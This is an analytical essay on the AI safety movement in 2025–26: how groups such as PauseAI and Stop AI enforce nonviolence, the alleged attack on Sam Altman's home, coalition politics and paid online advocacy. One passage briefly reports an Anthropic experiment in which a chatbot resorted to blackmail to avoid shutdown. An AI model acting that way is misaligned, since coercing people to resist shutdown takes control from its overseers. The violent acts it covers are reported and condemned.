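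Anthropic's interests and the safety movement's have mostly aligned so far, because laws on transparency and testing require what Anthropic says it already does. They would conflict over a bill to halt the training of more powerful models, which PauseAI and MIRI want. If such a bill were introduced, Public First would have to decide whether to campaign for a law that could close down the main business of Anthropic, its largest known donor.

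## Can an AI safety coalition hold its members to its rules?

A movement's tactical rules bind only the people who accept them. PauseAI can expel a volunteer who chains a door shut, but it has no authority over Stop AI, and neither group has authority over a stranger who reads its posts and plans an arson attack. Opponents and much of the public don't make these distinctions and often judge everyone who warns about AI by whoever behaves worst.

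Nonviolent discipline, a campaign's ability to keep its own participants from using violence, gets harder to maintain as a movement grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one supporter in 100,000 commits a violent act each year. A movement of 5,000 then has about a 5% chance of at least one such act in a year, and a movement of 500,000 has a chance above 99%. If good rules halved that rate, the larger movement would still have a 92% chance. So a mass movement can't let its reputation depend on never having a violent supporter.

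The calculation leaves out people whom a movement steers away from violence, a benefit that PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) emphasises. If there are enough of them, a growing movement could reduce total violence while increasing the number of violent people with some link to it, and opponents would notice those links.

### The threat that locked down OpenAI's offices

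In November 2025 Stop AI had to enforce its rule of nonviolence against one of its founders, Sam Kirchner. According to the group, he assaulted a member who had refused to give him access to the group's funds, and he made statements renouncing nonviolence. The victim feared that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. Stop AI expelled him and told the police. On 21 November its members found his home unlocked and empty, and they warned the security teams of the major AI companies.

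That day OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside, according to WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Someone had called the police about a man making threats nearby, and an officer said on the police radio that the man might have bought weapons. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that callers said Kirchner had threatened to "murder people" at several OpenAI offices. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, and a senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff there was no sign of an active threat. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, so no court had tested these allegations.

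Expelling Kirchner did little to protect Stop AI's name. He had announced online, hours before the lockdown, that he was no longer part of the group, but OpenAI still described him in a message to staff as "from StopAI". Expulsion may also have cut off his remaining contact with people who could calm him down. After the alleged assault, he had met the other members, accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. But if Stop AI had kept him, it would have struggled to convince people that it took nonviolence seriously.

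Stop AI says it removed its other founder, Guido Reichstadter, in 2025 too, though UnHerd says he left that August amid internal disputes. He kept protesting without the group. He went on hunger strike outside Anthropic, and in December he was in jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI. A group can stop former members from using its name and money, but it can't stop them from protesting.

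A jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, aged 68, of offences including trespass and unlawful assembly over Stop AI's door blockade of February 2025, and the court scheduled her sentencing for June 2026. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*, police told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, and they refused. The protesters had sat down in front of a locked door, but the district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety". Stop AI's distinction between breaking the law and being dangerous is therefore hard to maintain in public, even when its members behave exactly as it asks.

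### The attack on Sam Altman's house

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's affidavit, alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a lit petrol bomb at Sam Altman's San Francisco property at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. Nobody was hurt. The complaint also alleges that at about 5 a.m. he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police say they found incendiary devices, kerosene and a document on him. The document discussed "our impending extinction", listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors, and said that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example". An affidavit like this has to show only enough evidence to justify an arrest.

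Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property and possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes petrol bombs. State prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, attempted arson and other offences. Jenkins called the attack "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life", according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). The public defender, Diamond Ward, said the defendant had been in an acute mental health crisis and called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The defendant pleaded not guilty to the attempted murder and arson charges on 5 May, according to Newsday (2026).

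The case had not reached trial by 8 July, when a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (Rodríguez, 2026) reports that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which generally means treatment instead of prosecution, but that his lawyers were not seeking it at that point. Police were also looking for a possible accomplice, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*), though that call alone is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

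Both protest groups had already applied their rules to him. PauseAI says he joined its public forum about two years before the attack, had no role in the organisation and attended none of its events. None of his 34 messages openly called for violence, but moderators thought one was ambiguous and warned him. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI says he joined its forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" When someone told him it would, he stopped posting.

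Stop AI's rule kept talk of violence off its forum, but it also meant nobody there heard from him again. Although his question looks alarming now, his December message could just as well have come from someone about to write to Congress. Suppose one of a forum's 5,000 posters is dangerous. Moderators who wrongly suspected only 2% of the harmless posters would still suspect about 100 innocent people, and at most one dangerous person.

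PauseAI banned Moreno-Gama after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as was normal for a ban, but stopped when the group realised that investigators might need them. Deleting them all would have looked like a cover-up, even though it was routine.

### Condemning violence while warning of extinction

Safety advocates condemned the attack at once. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* called such acts "morally wrong" as well as contrary to the group's aims. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective." Both rejected violence on principle, not just because they expected it to fail.

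Many people outside the movement did not join in. Transformer found Instagram users praising the attack under what looked like their full names, and one asked where to contribute to the suspect's bail. These comments show that some of the approval came from people over whom safety groups have no influence, though people who post jokes about a firebombing are not a representative sample of the public. Within two days of the attack, police arrested two other people over shots fired at Altman's house, then released both while they investigated. Neither had any reported connection with Moreno-Gama.

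The attack clearly did not end public demand for regulation, since hostility to AI was still strong in the November elections. But the election results can't show whether the attack hurt the movement, because candidates who favoured regulation might have done even better if it had not happened.

OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed incendiary language from "doomers". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of the movement, told Goldman that warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology. He thinks ignoring their concerns can feed resentment.

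The document that police say they found gives Weiss-Blatt's view some support, because it used the risk of extinction to justify killing. The defence says the suspect was psychotic, and both explanations could be partly true. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* notes that Altman himself wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That is a good reply to OpenAI, but it doesn't show whether such language makes violence more likely.

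A group can forbid threats and violent images without giving up much. But if it also forbade its members to say that AI may kill everyone, those who believe it would have to hide their main reason for campaigning, which would break the movement's own rule of candour.

The Center for AI Safety enforced a limit on language when it parted with John Sherman over his remark about burning down AI labs. It had employed him for little more than two weeks, and said that the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. He had made the remark on a podcast, so a search before hiring him might have found it. Parting with him protected the Center's own name, but he remained a spokesman for the movement. By the end of November 2025 he had started a new organisation to tell the general public about the risk of extinction.

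### Separate names and shared funders

PauseAI US enforces its rules more strictly than most groups. Its volunteers sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers inspect the signs at its protests and reject some, such as those showing blood, and they assign a volunteer to make sure the group doesn't block the pavement. Its leader, Holly Elmore, said of Stop AI's founders, "I kicked them out." Enforcing these rules takes up volunteers' time, and the separate international PauseAI organisation has run on less than $600,000 since 2023.

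A group with its own name can still have to answer for other people's conduct. After the lockdown, PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group's founding, but disclosed that it had organised a protest outside OpenAI with Kirchner in February 2024, when he was using the name No AGI. When Transformer published its guide to the groups that week, PauseAI supporters complained that it had labelled them all "anti-AI", and the site added a clarification. If specialist journalists blur the groups together, voters will too. The attack on Altman's house also forced Elmore to answer questions about a man she didn't know, the week she was preparing a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress.

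The groups also share donors. According to Goldman, the Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest funder. It also pays for online videos about AI and funds the publisher of Transformer. Critics can point to that money as evidence that the groups are one campaign under several names. But a shared funder can enforce rules that the groups can't enforce on each other, because it can stop funding them.

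### What the allies bring and what they want

Alliances are harder to police than the movement's own groups, because allies agree to a shared demand but keep their own methods. The table draws on Leicht in *The Flood*, on Transformer, and on events described earlier.

| Ally | What it brings | What it wants | What happens to extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | Members and election money | Protection for jobs | Secondary; Leicht expects them to refuse a deal that gives up state laws for it |
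| Child-safety groups | Sympathy in both parties; help in defeating the 2025 moratorium | Protection for children, including through state laws | Same as for unions |
| Opponents of data centres | Local campaigns that win votes | No data centre nearby | Mostly absent; a company can build elsewhere |
| Bernie Sanders | A national audience on the left | Limits on the power of billionaires | Present; he has campaigned on it directly |
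| Steve Bannon | An audience on the populist right; help in defeating the moratorium | No exemption from state laws for technology companies | Present at times; he gave MIRI's leaders airtime |

Sanders is the clearest example of an ally taking up the founders' concern. He met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026. He also appeared in a widely viewed video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer and founder of the nonprofit Palisade Research, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

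Sanders, Bannon, several unions and a conservative think tank have all endorsed a joint declaration on AI. Its priorities include "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies". A union official can read the first as a promise about jobs, and a safety researcher as a demand to prevent loss of control. This ambiguity helps to collect signatures, but a bill would have to remove it by specifying what companies must do.

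That problem arose in 2026 with the Great American AI Act, a draft bill of nearly 300 pages from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. By Leicht's account, it would have turned the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and increased funding for the government's centre for AI standards. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it forcefully. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to the Public First network, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked this preemption to murders and school shootings. Leicht says the advertisements did not mention what the bill would do for safety, and that one ended with images of a vigil for dead children.

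Leicht thinks the safety groups made two reasonable bets when they counted on a better deal later and joined a very wide alliance to defeat the 2025 moratorium. The alliance was good at blocking a bill because its members only had to agree that they disliked it. To pass one, they would all have to accept the same compromise. If five partners would each accept 60% of the possible compromises, and their preferences were unrelated, only about 8% would suit all five. Leicht warns that safety's champions could end up acting like labor unions in disguise.

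He liked the draft, so he is not a neutral judge of the advertisements. He also concedes that the draft was very unlikely to pass, so the alliance probably did not prevent advocates from getting a law. He worries more that politicians who care about safety but disagree with the alliance about copyright, privacy or the economy may see what happened to Trahan and decide to say nothing. He wants many separate organisations that can each speak to a different political camp, rather than a few that depend on the same partners.

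Leicht fairly presents the opposing argument that Democrats are likely to lead any regulation of technology, and that no Democrat can build a majority while opposing unions, child-safety groups and public opinion as well as the industry. Alexander McCoy argues that the people AI already harms belong at the centre of the movement because they are "going to fight the hardest". PauseAI reports that a member of the European Parliament agreed with it but said she needed more public support before she could act. Sherman compares today's safety groups to islands that need an ocean to connect them.

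These replies explain how extinction risk could be considered, but not what would keep it in the final text. To protect it, safety groups could write down, before joining an alliance, which provisions a bill must contain to have their support. They would have to be willing to leave if the other members traded those provisions away. The argument over the Trahan–Obernolte draft suggests that some groups instead made the protection of state laws their essential condition. They may have been right to, since state laws are the strongest safety rules the country has.

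Katja Grace's argument that involving the public is fairly safe fits this record reasonably well. The alliance's worst result so far is the loss of a compromise that would probably have failed anyway. Excluding the public from safety organisations would not have stopped Moreno-Gama from encountering the idea of extinction, which anyone could read about in a bestselling book. But Grace's argument is mainly about bad policy, which legislators can repeal. If a supporter killed an executive, nothing could undo it, and the political damage might last for years.

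### Paying for influence online

Safety groups have also begun to pay video creators who are not members. ControlAI told The Philadelphia Inquirer that its YouTube channel's videos had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator received 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show *SciShow* that it sponsored received 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 video projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for creators, requires 60% of what they make during it to be about AI's effects on society.

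A sponsor can't control a creator's opinions, even when it sets the subject. Hank Green, who made a paid post for ControlAI on his science channel, said he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. His independence makes the arrangement more honest, and probably more persuasive, but viewers who like him may come away less worried than ControlAI would want.

The rule against exaggeration is also hard to keep in online video, where exaggerating can attract more viewers. Drew Spartz, who runs a popular channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. He said the video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and that it then reached 10 million views. The title had some basis in the research, so it is hard to say that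 he broke any rule. One of ControlAI's collaborations promised a "17-Second Trick" that could stop AI from killing the viewer.

The public knows these figures because the safety groups gave them to a reporter or published them. Industry super PACs must report their donors and spending to federal election officials. Those reports list the firms a super PAC pays, but can omit the creators those firms hire. Money that passes through other companies, as some of Leading the Future's reportedly did, is even harder to trace. Viewers learn little from either side's disclosures unless the video itself names the sponsor.

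### The backlash of September 2026

Opponents attacked the movement over its funding that autumn. On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts warning about AI. The posts had 173 million views within weeks. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) cites polling by Blue Rose Research which suggested that AI had risen further among the public's concerns in a week than in the previous year. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, said the industry needed ways to pace development.

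Critics responded almost immediately, saying that people who warn about AI were running a paid influence campaign, either for the left or to entrench Anthropic and OpenAI. Johnston collected more than 10,000 Twitter posts from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and attacking METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. All nine became much more common just after Coxon resigned. President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

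Johnston found that much of the activity came from accounts linked to Leading the Future, its backer Andreessen Horowitz, the White House and other political groups. Some very active accounts had no known industry ties, and a few belonged to people on the left who see talk of extinction as industry hype. He searched for accounts making these attacks, so his data can show which of them posted most, but not what the public believed. The timing does not prove coordination, because thousands of people reacting to the same viral posts would also have produced a sudden rise.

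The critics were right, as Johnston acknowledges, that many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI. He also agrees that any powerful interest deserves scepticism. But knowing who paid for a claim only gives people a reason to check it, and he points out that the same applies to the industry's own accounts. Safety groups that publish their spending make this kind of attack easier, but they would suffer far more damage if a journalist uncovered a hidden payment.

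### Which rules can a coalition enforce?

Organisations can enforce rules on people who need something they control. The Center for AI Safety controlled Sherman's job. Stop AI controlled a bank account, and if its story is accurate, refusing Kirchner the money did more to prevent harm than expelling him did. A group that drafts a joint declaration controls the text and the list of signatories, so it could require everyone who signs to reject violence and remove anyone who later praised violence, but it could not ask Bannon or Sanders to soften what they say on other subjects.

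Funders could go further by attaching conditions to their grants. A ban on illegal protest is easy to check, because arrests leave records. To enforce a ban on exaggeration, someone would have to decide whether the advertisements against Trahan, or the word "murder" in a video title, counted as exaggeration. A dominant funder could make those decisions, but then the whole movement would depend on its judgement. Leicht's proposal for many independent organisations and donors would avoid that, but it would make every rule easier to escape, because a group that lost one donor for breaking a rule could go to another.

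Nobody in the movement has this kind of hold over former members, visitors to a public forum or admirers on Instagram. Groups can only notice danger early and tell someone with the power to act. PauseAI and Stop AI could share warnings about threats without agreeing on blockades or anything else, though a careless system would report many harmless people. The system would also depend on how the police responded. Two Stop AI organisers said members had called the San Francisco police about Kirchner several days before the lockdown, and that nothing came of it.
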